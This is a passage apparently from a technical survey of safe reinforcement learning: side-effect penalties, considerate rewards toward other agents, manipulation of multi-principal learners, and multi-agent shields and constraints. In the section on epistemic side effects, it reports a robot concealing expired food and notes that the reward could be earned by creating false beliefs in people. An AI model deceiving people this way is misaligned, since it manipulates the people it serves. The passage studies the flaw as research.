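where $\varnothing$ is doing nothing and $Q_1$ is the total reward attainable after the action under an auxiliary reward function. The method can average the difference over several such functions, but one was enough. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning $Q_1$ before it trained on the penalised reward.

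Side effects were changes to green cell patterns relative to how the patterns would have developed without the agent. The table compares the results with those of PPO, which had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
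| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a simple penalty on every difference from the starting state. It reduced side effects more than attainable utility did on two of the static tasks, but on the task where new cells appear at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

The agent's behavior still depended heavily on the penalty weight, $\lambda$. The main tests raised $\lambda$ gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent can make serious mistakes during training. The SafeLife tests measured side effects on cell patterns, and the method does not model other agents, so the results do not show whether the agent would interfere with a person's lunch.

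Designers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may skip the safe range and take the agent from inaction to harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during use, much as an algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a chosen target. Their method needs some harm to learn from, so it suits mistakes people can tolerate.

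### Agents that use tools

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models that send messages, edit files and call other programs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) attaches to each tool call a declaration of whether and how someone could reverse the call, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. A gate that blocks the agent's own irreversible calls does not create the incentive to interfere with others seen in the sandwich example, because the agent gets no reward for keeping the world reversible. Training agents to avoid needless calls is a separate problem. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training that added examples of bad calls did no better than ordinary training on the same good examples.

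A penalty with an inaction baseline is harder for the agent to compute, because it has to predict both what its action would do and what would happen without it. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested how well 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, predict the effects of actions described in text. On one group of 32 questions about how side effects spread, the models were right 38% of the time. Average success was also about 22 points lower when an action changed something it did not name than when it changed two or more things, all of which it named. A model that makes such errors could attribute someone else's change to itself, or overlook a change it caused.

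*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. Better predictions would not change that. If the delivery robot can open every door with its badge, it loses no reachable states when a door locks behind it, even if a person without a badge can no longer get through.

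## Leaving other agents able to reach their own goals

Suppose a door locks behind the delivery robot, and Ana, a colleague without a badge, can't get to her meeting. The robot has obstructed Ana by leaving her less able to reach her own goals, even though it didn't interfere with anything she was doing. To detect this, the robot has to compare what Ana could do before it acted with what she can do now.

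Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define this comparison for planners that know the result of every action. A plan has a "goal side effect" if another agent could reach some goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards. Given a list $H$ of goals $G$ and the agents $i$ who may want them, the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score:

$$\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ after the plan}\,\big]$$

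If the weight $w(G,i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ acts next and wants $G$, minimizing the score gives the next agent the best chance of still reaching its goal.

In their main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot cross oil. The direct route to a factory cuts a beaver off from a tree and a pile of wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. A planner that minimised the number of changes to the world reduced them from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. The planner that minimised the score cleaned up some of the oil and blocked only one goal. The raccoon could still reach the fountain, but not by its planned path. Klassen and colleagues count this disruption to its plan separately, as a "policy side effect".

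Planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The new planner blocked no goals in the other 11 test problems, but ordinary planning had also blocked none in seven of them.

### A reward for what others can still do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, bring the idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent receives its ordinary reward $r_1$ until it finishes its task. On the last step, which leads to state $s'$, it receives

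$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each value function $V$ gives the total reward that someone else can expect from $s'$ onwards. $P(V)$ is the agent's belief about which value function is correct. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively.

The agent does not need to know how many other agents there are or what actions they can take. But a value function reflects what a person wants, what they are able to do and how they will pursue it, so someone has to supply that knowledge. In most of the experiments, the agent knew the correct value function. The other agents followed fixed policies and acted only after the agent had finished.

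Without discounting, the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is a special case of Alamdari and colleagues' method in which every value function is the agent's own. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two in a simulated kitchen, using a version of the future-task reward without a baseline. The table lists the robot's extra steps, then the next cook's.

| Robot's reward | Fridge left open | Peanut traces | Salt shaker | Cold oven |
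|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Future tasks with the robot's abilities | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The future-task robot cleaned the kitchen but did not disinfect it, because it had no allergy itself. It also put the salt on a high shelf that a shorter cook took longer to reach.

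Another version protects options instead of outcomes. It replaces the sum over value functions with the probability that the next person can start what they want to do:

$$\sum_{I} P(I)\;\mathbf{1}[\,s' \in I\,]$$

Here $I$ is the set of states in which a person can start a particular task, such as collecting a package. This version requires less knowledge, since the robot does not have to estimate how much the package is worth to anyone. It also ignores how hard the task will be once the person has started.

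### How behaviour changes with the weight

The experiment with options shows how the weight $\alpha_2$ affects the robot's behavior. A robot borrows the only key to a mail room and can return it to any of three places. Five people are equally likely to need the key next, and each step the robot takes carries a penalty of 1. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, it leaves the key in the nearest room, which only two of them can enter. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it walks to a room that four can enter, and with $\alpha_2 = 25$, it walks to the common area, which all five can enter. Each additional person who can get the key is worth $\alpha_2/5$ steps to the robot, so the fifth person is worth one step when $\alpha_2 = 5$ and five steps when $\alpha_2 = 25$.

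A larger $\alpha_2$ does not always produce a better result. In a workshop with one key, a robot with $\alpha_2 = 0$ left without returning the key, and the next worker could not build anything. With a small positive weight, the robot returned the key and lost almost no reward. At higher weights, the robot also hauled materials for the next worker, and their average reward fell because the robot lost more by doing this than the worker gained.

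### Two people and one cart

When the robot's actions affect several people, the builder also has to choose how to combine their values. Suppose the delivery robot has borrowed a cart. Ana needs it next to move chairs, and Ben needs it to take files to the archive. Each person's value is minus the number of steps their job will take. The robot can leave the cart in three places, all equally convenient for the robot.

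Adding the two values ranks the places in the same way as the expected value above, if Ana and Ben are equally likely to come next. Alamdari and colleagues also propose using the lowest value, $\min_V V(s')$, or counting only losses relative to the starting state $s_0$:

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

| Where the robot leaves the cart | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worst-off | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
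| By Ana's desk | −2 | −14 | −16 | −14 | −20 |
| In the hall | −10 | −9 | −19 | −10 | −22 |
| Where it was | −6 | −12 | −18 | −12 | −18 |

(The last column adds the capped values without halving them.)

The three rules put the cart in three different places. Under the sum, it goes to Ana's desk, because she saves four steps and Ben loses only two. Under the worst-off rule, it goes in the hall, although the hall has the lowest sum. Under the losses-only rule, it stays where it was, because Ana's gain can't offset Ben's loss. Alamdari and colleagues found the same split in a grid where six agents shared a doll.

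The worst-off rule protects the worst-off person only if each value function belongs to a different person. If the value functions are all guesses about one person, Ana, the agent plans for the guess under which she fares worst.

Under the losses-only rule, the agent may still do harm and then just enough good to balance it, as Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in an earlier version of *Be Considerate*. If the robot breaks Ana's mug and moves the cart a few steps closer to her, her value may be unchanged.

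### What other people know

Even if the cart is within Ana's reach, she may not know where to look for it. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend the considerate reward to cover changes in what people know or believe. They replace $V(s')$ with $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is everything the person has observed. Two identical kitchens can then have different values, depending on what the person saw the robot do.

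In one set of tests, a robot took utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. A robot that optimized only for its own task put everything in the cupboard that was quickest for it, and a person looking for the dishes lost seven steps. If that person gave up after checking one cupboard, they never found the dishes. A second robot took the person's goals into account but assumed they could see everything, so it moved both sets to the more convenient cupboard, and a person looking for the utensils lost one step. A third robot accounted for what the person could observe and put everything back where it had been. This took the robot four extra steps, but the person lost none. It also walked around a wet-floor sign that the other robots knocked over.

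In the last, more troubling test, a cupboard contains expired food, and a person who sees it will eat it and get sick. The robot closes the cupboard so the person doesn't learn the food is there. A warning would also have protected them, but the robot couldn't give one. The robot's reward depends on the person's beliefs only through their effect on the person's expected reward, so a robot could also earn it by creating a useful false belief. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot penalise false beliefs directly and call for explicit models of what people believe.

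### When the robot's guesses are wrong

In the kitchen experiment, the robot that assumed everyone shared its abilities was trying to help, but the person with the allergy still could not cook. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that an agent with inaccurate beliefs about others' values can fail to accommodate them or actively harm them. If $P(V)$ assigns zero probability to someone's needs, the robot does not take those needs into account.

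Klassen and colleagues suggest using inverse reinforcement learning to obtain these beliefs. They leave this to future work and wrote the human policies in their experiments by hand.

Tong and colleagues, whose agent broke a vat to save a drowning person, estimate others' interests from the agent's own experience. The agent learns values $Q_i$ for $N$ random reward functions while it acts. It then puts itself in the other person's position, $s^{\text{other}}$, and compares its action $a$ with doing nothing:

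$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\Big)$$

Random rewards avoid a weakness of Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman's *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), whose agent projects its own rewards onto others and so relies on them wanting similar things. In a layout with occupied and empty vats, Tong and colleagues' agent freed the trapped person in 99.7% of episodes and left about half of the vats intact. In most layouts, its behaviour hardly changed when Tong and colleagues varied the weights on empathy and side effects between 1 and 20, but with both weights at 1 it smashed empty vats to save time.

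The method still assumes that a situation is as good or bad for others as it would be for the agent. Tong and colleagues built the grid so that the agent itself gets stuck if it enters a vat, and it learns from this that being in one is bad. The delivery robot can open every door with its badge, so it would not rate Ana's position behind the locked door as bad.

### Whose goals count

A robot can obstruct one person to protect another. In a test by Alamdari and colleagues, three agents take turns walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks on it. The robot crosses the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 0 and walks around it if the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it builds a fence, losing 50 itself and forcing the third agent to take the longer path. The fence is worth building because each trampling counts as a loss of 200 at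 that weight, even though the robot gives the third agent the same weight as itself.

Protecting a list of goals can do similar damage to any goal not on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disrupt its surroundings further to preserve the listed goals, and so block goals that nobody considered.

Many assistants serve one user, and their objectives ignore everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how much a bystander's actions still influenced what happened three steps later. They tested four kinds of assistant, each with two objectives and in 100 random grids. The bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant and its objective. The figure was highest for an assistant that inferred its user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three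 steps, and lowest for one with the same powers that aimed to increase its user's influence.

These figures compare the trained assistant with a random one, so they count a failure to help the bystander as a loss of influence. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant never moved the box, but a random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident. When Yang and colleagues gave the user's and the bystander's influence equal weight, the bystander gained influence in 52% of 106 affected grids, with no significant change in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

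Equal weights also mean little if people's rewards are on different scales. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest sum without changing that person's own best policy. The robot therefore can't tell from watching Ben whether his rewards should be twice as large. If they are doubled, the sums for the cart become −30, −28 and −30, and the robot leaves the cart in the hall instead of by Ana's desk.

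Their alternative is to use voting rules, which depend only on how each person ranks the policies. Under the Borda count, for example, a person's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one, and so on. In the cart example, every place gets two points, so the vote is a tie. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia apply such rules to all possible policies, scoring each by the share of policies that a person likes less. Using ranks removes the problem of scale, but it also discards information about how much is at stake, so someone who would be locked out gets no more say than someone who would walk a few extra steps.

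*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests voting within groups, or giving more weight to people with lower expected rewards. The builder still has to decide who belongs to which group, or how much extra weight the worse-off should get.

### Overstated needs

If the robot asks people about their needs and adds up the answers, Ben gains by reporting double his actual need. The robot then moves the cart to the hall, which shortens his job from 14 steps to 9 and lengthens Ana's from 2 to 10. This particular lie doesn't work under the losses-only rule, because leaving the cart in place harms nobody, however people scale their answers.

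Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that people can still gain by exaggerating their preferences when a robot learns from their behaviour. Suppose a robot imitates the average of two demonstrations. If Ana visits the archive twice and Ben wants the robot to go six times, he can demonstrate ten visits to bring the average to six. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly finds the most profitable false demonstration for a common family of learning methods. They also apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences, the method must choose at random between rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person decide.

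Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from work that matters to the person doing it. If Ben really has to make ten trips to the archive, he loses an afternoon by exaggerating. They prove that honesty is the best strategy if people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations. In a vote among three people with three alternatives, giving those results as much weight as the robot's later choice cut the share of preferences that allow manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9. This protection is weak if one afternoon of demonstrations determines what the robot does for years, because the later benefit of a false demonstration can easily outweigh the immediate loss.

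### Unwanted help

In the cold-oven test, the robot spent one step turning on the oven and saved the next cook two. If there is only a 20% chance that the next person wants to bake, the expected saving is 0.4 steps, and with $\alpha_2 = 1$ the robot leaves the oven off. With $\alpha_2 = 10$, the saving counts as 4 steps, so the robot turns the oven on even though the next person probably doesn't want to bake. The value functions would have to include the dangers and costs of a hot oven to prevent this.

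Alamdari and colleagues respond with the losses-only rule, which gives the robot no reward for making people better off than they were at the start. But this rule measures losses from the starting state, the same baseline that made agents take the sushi. If Ana eats a sandwich that Ben was hoping for, the robot loses reward, so it again has a reason to hide the sandwich from her. The paper leaves other baselines to future work.

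A robot that has lost the mail-room key is penalized for the loss only when it finishes, so it may prefer never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the expected-value version if the robot can always finish, every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting. The delivery robot doesn't have this problem because its day always ends after 500 steps.

The experiments in *Be Considerate* (2022) could not have produced the sandwich problem, because nobody else acted until the robot had finished. The 2021 version also covers people who act at the same time as the robot, by giving the robot a share of their expected reward at every step. A robot that keeps carrying a tool it no longer needs then loses reward for as long as someone else is waiting for the tool. In this version, the robot must know people's rewards instead of their value functions, and the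 method still assumes that their policies stay fixed whatever the robot does.

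## Exploring while other agents act and learn

People change their routes when a robot keeps getting in their way, and a second robot in the building may be learning too. Each such change alters the environment that the delivery robot has been measuring. If $a_i$ is the robot's action and the others choose actions $a_{-i}$ by their policies $\pi_{-i}$, the robot observes the transition probabilities

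$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$P_i$ changes whenever another agent's policy does, even if $P$, which describes the building, never changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected total reward can change even if its own policy stays the same, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer apply.

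### A corridor that two robots cannot share

Suppose a corridor is one robot wide. The delivery robot's home is at the east end, and a cleaning robot's home is at the west end. Each can drive home through the corridor when the other isn't in it, and each has certified the corridor as a way back. If they enter from opposite ends, they meet in the middle and neither gets home. One of them could back out, but both computed their return policies for an empty corridor, so both wait for the way to clear.

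The delivery robot's way home is blocked on 1% of its first 1,000 trips. Its estimated chance of getting home is 99%, which satisfies a safety level of $\delta = 0.98$. The cleaning robot then learns that the corridor saves time and starts blocking the way on 30% of trips. The delivery robot averages over its whole record, so it makes about 36 more trips before its estimate drops below 98%. Someone has to free it on about 11 of those trips.

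If the robot used only its last 50 trips, it would notice the change after about seven trips. But even at the old 1% blockage rate, 9% of 50-trip records would contain two or more blockages, which would make the robot give up a good route.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes including the time an agent needs to adapt in the definition of safety. A region counts as unsafe if the agent forecasts that conditions there will change faster than it can adapt, even if the region is harmless now.

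### Adding up and dividing risk

Ten robots that each have an independent 1% chance of a fall per day have a $1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$ chance of at least one fall on a given day. Correlation between their falls can change this to anything from 1% to 10%. If all ten slip on the same wet days, the chance is 1%, but ten robots fall at once. If no two ever fall on the same day, the chance is 10%. The expected number of falls is 0.1 per day in every case, so correlation does not affect whether the robots meet a limit on expected cost.

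A builder who wants to keep the group's chance below $\delta$ can give robot $i$ a limit $\delta_i$ and rely on

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any robot falls}) \le \sum_i \delta_i$$

If the group limit is 1%, each of the ten robots can have a limit of 0.1%, however their risks are correlated. Assuming independence would raise this only to 0.1005%, so the assumption is hardly worth making. The shares can also differ, so that a robot working beside the stairwell could have 0.55% and the other nine 0.05% each.

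Collision risk grows faster than the number of robots, because collisions involve pairs. Ten robots form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of colliding, the chance of at least one collision is 4.4% for ten robots and 17% for twenty. Checking each robot separately can miss this risk entirely. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

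### Learning under a shared limit

Gu and colleagues' algorithm, MACPO, extends constrained policy optimization to a team whose members share one reward and have their own cost limits. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. If the team moves from policies $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, agent $i$'s expected cost satisfies

$$J_C^i(\bar\pi) \le J_C^i(\pi) + L^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu \sum_h D(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

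$L^i$ estimates the effect of the agent's own change. $D$ measures how much a policy has changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the state where it changed most. $A_{\max}$ is the most that one action can change expected future cost, relative to the policy's average. The sum covers every agent, so the more the early agents change their policies, the less the later ones can change theirs. Gu and colleagues prove that a team that respects this bound stays within its limits at every update and that its reward never falls.

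The permitted changes are tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, $\nu$ is 39,600. If an agent is 5 units below its cost limit and $L^i$ is zero, the divergences can add up to only 0.00013. One agent could then shift a 50% action probability to 50.8%, or ten agents could each shift one to 50.25%.

The practical version takes larger steps by averaging $D$ over states and approximating the costs, so the proof no longer covers it. In simulated tests, separate agents controlled different parts of a robot's body. They started with unsafe policies, but their costs soon fell to nearly zero.

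MACPO did much worse in a later test by Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, where three robots push a package around obstacles. They argue that a shared penalty can cause deadlock if it blames all three robots equally for a collision. One robot may need to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but equal blame discourages all three. Their method calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, then divides the cost in proportion:

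$$\tilde c_i = N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}$$

Here $\Delta c$ is the increase in the episode's worst violation so far, $z_i$ is the sensitivity to robot $i$'s action, and $N$ is the number of robots. With sensitivities of 6, 1 and 1 and an increase of 0.4, the robots receive costs of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.15, which still average 0.4.

With one obstacle, the team delivered the package without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for a Lagrangian method and zero for MACPO. With three obstacles, the team's rate fell to 3.5%. The method needs a simulator that can calculate how each action affects later states. It improves learning but doesn't guarantee that the agents will stay within the limit.

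In the MIT thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025), Feng traces many safety violations to algorithms that seek the best task performance at every update. Estimates from limited data are uncertain, so these algorithms often cross a safety limit when they are close to it. Feng's algorithm puts more weight on the limit when a violation is likely. A second method plans a series of short subgoals and uses safe reinforcement learning to reach each one. In tests that included several agents, it cut risk by up to 74.2% in two-dimensional navigation and up to 49.3% in navigation from images. A partner that keeps learning would make estimates near a limit even less reliable.

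Teams can also explore faster by sharing data. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) requires expected reward in every round to stay above a fixed fraction of a baseline policy's reward. When $N$ agents communicate only with their neighbours, collaboration reduces the reward lost while learning by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. In this setting, however, the agents' choices do not block one another.

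### Predicting what others will do

An agent that cannot coordinate with others can try to predict them. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, separate individual safety, such as staying off low ground, from joint safety, such as keeping two rovers apart. Their agent knows the dynamics and which joint states are unsafe, and sees everyone's states and actions. It works as follows:

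1. It models the reward with a Gaussian process, as SafeMDP models its safety feature, and keeps the actions that look individually safe and leave a way back.
2. It assumes that the others want the same reward and explore by some mixture of optimism and Boltzmann exploration. It fits that mixture to each agent's past actions.
3. It calculates a cautious estimate of the probability that each of its own actions avoids a jointly unsafe state, using upper bounds on the others' action probabilities.
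4. Among the actions that pass both tests, it picks the best for its objective. If none passes, it takes the one least likely to end in a jointly unsafe state.

In a simulated area of Mars, Zhu and colleagues' agent moved among 19 rovers that did not try to avoid danger. It was safer than all the alternatives and earned more reward than those that pursued reward. One alternative ruled out many good routes because it assumed that the other rovers moved at random. When the objective was exploration, their agent visited slightly fewer new places than a version of SafeMDP but was much safer.

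The theorems cover the accuracy of the reward and value estimates, not the chance of a collision. The experiments accepted any action whose estimated probability of avoiding joint danger was at least 70%, which is a weak requirement for a single step. The agent also looks only one step ahead, so it would enter the narrow corridor because the next square is free and discover the problem when it met the other robot. Because it fits one fixed mixture to each agent's whole history, it is slow to notice that a partner has learned something new.

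### Central and divided shields

A central shield checks the whole team's actions together. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built one that replaces unsafe combinations of actions while changing as few agents' actions as possible. The number of combinations grows quickly with team size. If each robot has five possible actions, two robots have 25 combinations and ten have about 9.8 million. The researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

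Another approach gives each small area its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. In a test where four agents swapped places, they collided about 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes without shields, and never with them. Penalties alone were less reliable. With one simple learning algorithm, high collision penalties made agents stop trying to reach their targets on two of the four maps.

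A shield that forbids only collisions would still let the two robots stop facing each other in the corridor, so the builder also has to forbid both from being inside at once. Each robot can then enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to enter. If each robot has its own shield, and that shield assumes the other robot will enter, both robots are allowed only to wait.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with promises. If the cleaning robot's shield makes the cleaning robot wait, the delivery robot's shield can let the delivery robot enter. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gave an earlier method for systems where the agents' dependencies never form a loop. Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together, so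 two agents can rely on each other.

In one of their tests, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. A worst-case shield keeps the runner out because a holder might leave, closing the way back and trapping it. If each holder promises to stay, the runner can go through. In three of the six test environments, no set of worst-case shields could meet the safety requirement. The agents learn which set of promises earns the most reward, and they stay safe while learning because they choose only among sets that have already passed the safety check.

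Splitting a shield among agents is harder when each agent can see only part of its environment. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested robots that cannot communicate and choose at random among the actions their shields allow. The table shows results on a crowded 4-by-4 grid.

| Robots and sight | Shield | Collided | All reached targets | Shield had no safe action |
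|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 73% | 27% | – |
| Two, seeing two squares | Cautious | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Two, seeing two squares | Permissive | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Three, seeing one square | Permissive | 0% | 26% | 41% |
| Three, seeing two squares | Permissive | 0% | 53% | 2% |

### Trained teams and strangers

A developer who trains a whole team of agents can control how each one learns and acts, but has no such control over agents outside the team, which adapt to what the robot does. Safety guarantees differ in how much they require of these other agents.

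| Method | What the others must do | With a stranger in the team |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO, in theory (Gu and colleagues) | Update in turn and by small enough steps | The cost bound no longer applies |
| Prediction (Zhu and colleagues) | Want the same reward and explore in an assumed way | The estimates are reliable only if the stranger fits the assumptions |
| Central shield (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Let the shield replace their actions | No guarantee unless the shield controls the stranger too |
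| Promises (Adalat and colleagues) | Keep every promise | No guarantee once the stranger breaks a promise |
| Worst-case shield for one robot | Stay within the actions that the model allows | The guarantee holds, but the robot may be unable to move |

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a game in which two players have opposite goals and share constraints. It assumes that the players' states change independently, so neither player can block the other's way down a corridor.

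A familiar partner can also become unreliable if it keeps learning. Suppose two robots each get a reward of 4 for carrying a crate together. A robot that tries to lift the crate alone gets 0, and one that carries small parcels instead always gets 3. Trying to lift the crate is better on average if the partner joins in more than 75% of the time. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) show in *The Price of Paranoia* that a partner's exploration can push an ordinary learner below such a threshold. From there, learning keeps making cooperation less likely, and the pair never recovers.

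Risk aversion makes this worse. A robot that maximises its average reward over the worst 10% of outcomes lifts the crate only if the partner joins at least 97.5% of the time. A willing partner that explores on 5% of its attempts falls short of that. Ganguly and colleagues prove a similar result for a related risk measure, using a normal approximation. They recommend applying the caution to learning instead, by multiplying each update by

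$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the partner cooperates and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The robot then learns more slowly from an unpredictable partner. In repeated two-player games, this kept cooperation near 100% under heavy noise that made other methods fail, although it too failed when the partner changed extremely fast.

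### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot that plans for the worst case of how people might move can be left with no safe path. Someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within three metres after two seconds, so under this assumption one approaching person blocks a corridor two metres wide. *Frozone* (2020) describes the "freezing robot problem" as occurring when a robot's collision-avoidance system finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. The robot then stops or moves back and forth indefinitely.

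*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work which argued that a robot can freeze in a crowd even if it knows everyone's exact path, unless it also models cooperation. People make room for someone who walks towards them, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed cannot take this into account.

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), eight simulated agents have to pass through a narrow corridor, four from each side. Their reward depends on distance to the goal. Agents that pursued only this reward collided more often and got stuck, so the agents had to explore moves that temporarily took them farther from the goal. In a real corridor, people would be in the way while a robot learned such moves.

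In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a square three metres wide, then tested it with up to 21. Geometric planners stayed safe in such crowds but often froze, while earlier learned planners often collided. The new robot's penalty for being close to people shrinks as more of them surround it. It reached its goal in over 99% of episodes, and in 86% it did so without a collision. It froze much less than the geometric planners, but its collision rate is still too high for a hospital corridor. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed rules, so the test does not show what happens when people learn that the robot will give way.

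### Recognising these failures

An operator who records when each partner's policy changes can check whether violations rise afterwards. Suppose the delivery robot used to have a violation on 1% of days, but has one on three of the 20 days after the cleaning robot is updated. At the old rate, three or more such days would occur by chance about once in 1,000 such periods. The operator should suspend the old certificates, even though the delivery robot's own policy has not changed. If a violation could be fatal, the operator should retest the two robots together in a simulator before releasing the update, rather than wait for violations.

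Counting accidents does not detect deadlock, just as it does not detect excessive caution in a single robot. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one obstacle, the team avoided contact in 82% of episodes but delivered the package without contact in only 35.6%, so it failed to deliver in more than half of the episodes without contact. Counting finished trips and long stops would reveal these failures.

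Safety with unfamiliar partners must be tested separately, because 10,000 episodes with one partner are evidence about only that partner. Suppose the builder draws 59 partners at random from those the robot will meet and tests the robot with each for long enough to expose any problem. If no violations occur, the result supports the claim that fewer than about 5% of partners cause a violation. The claim applies only to the partners' behavior during the test, before they had time to adapt to the robot.
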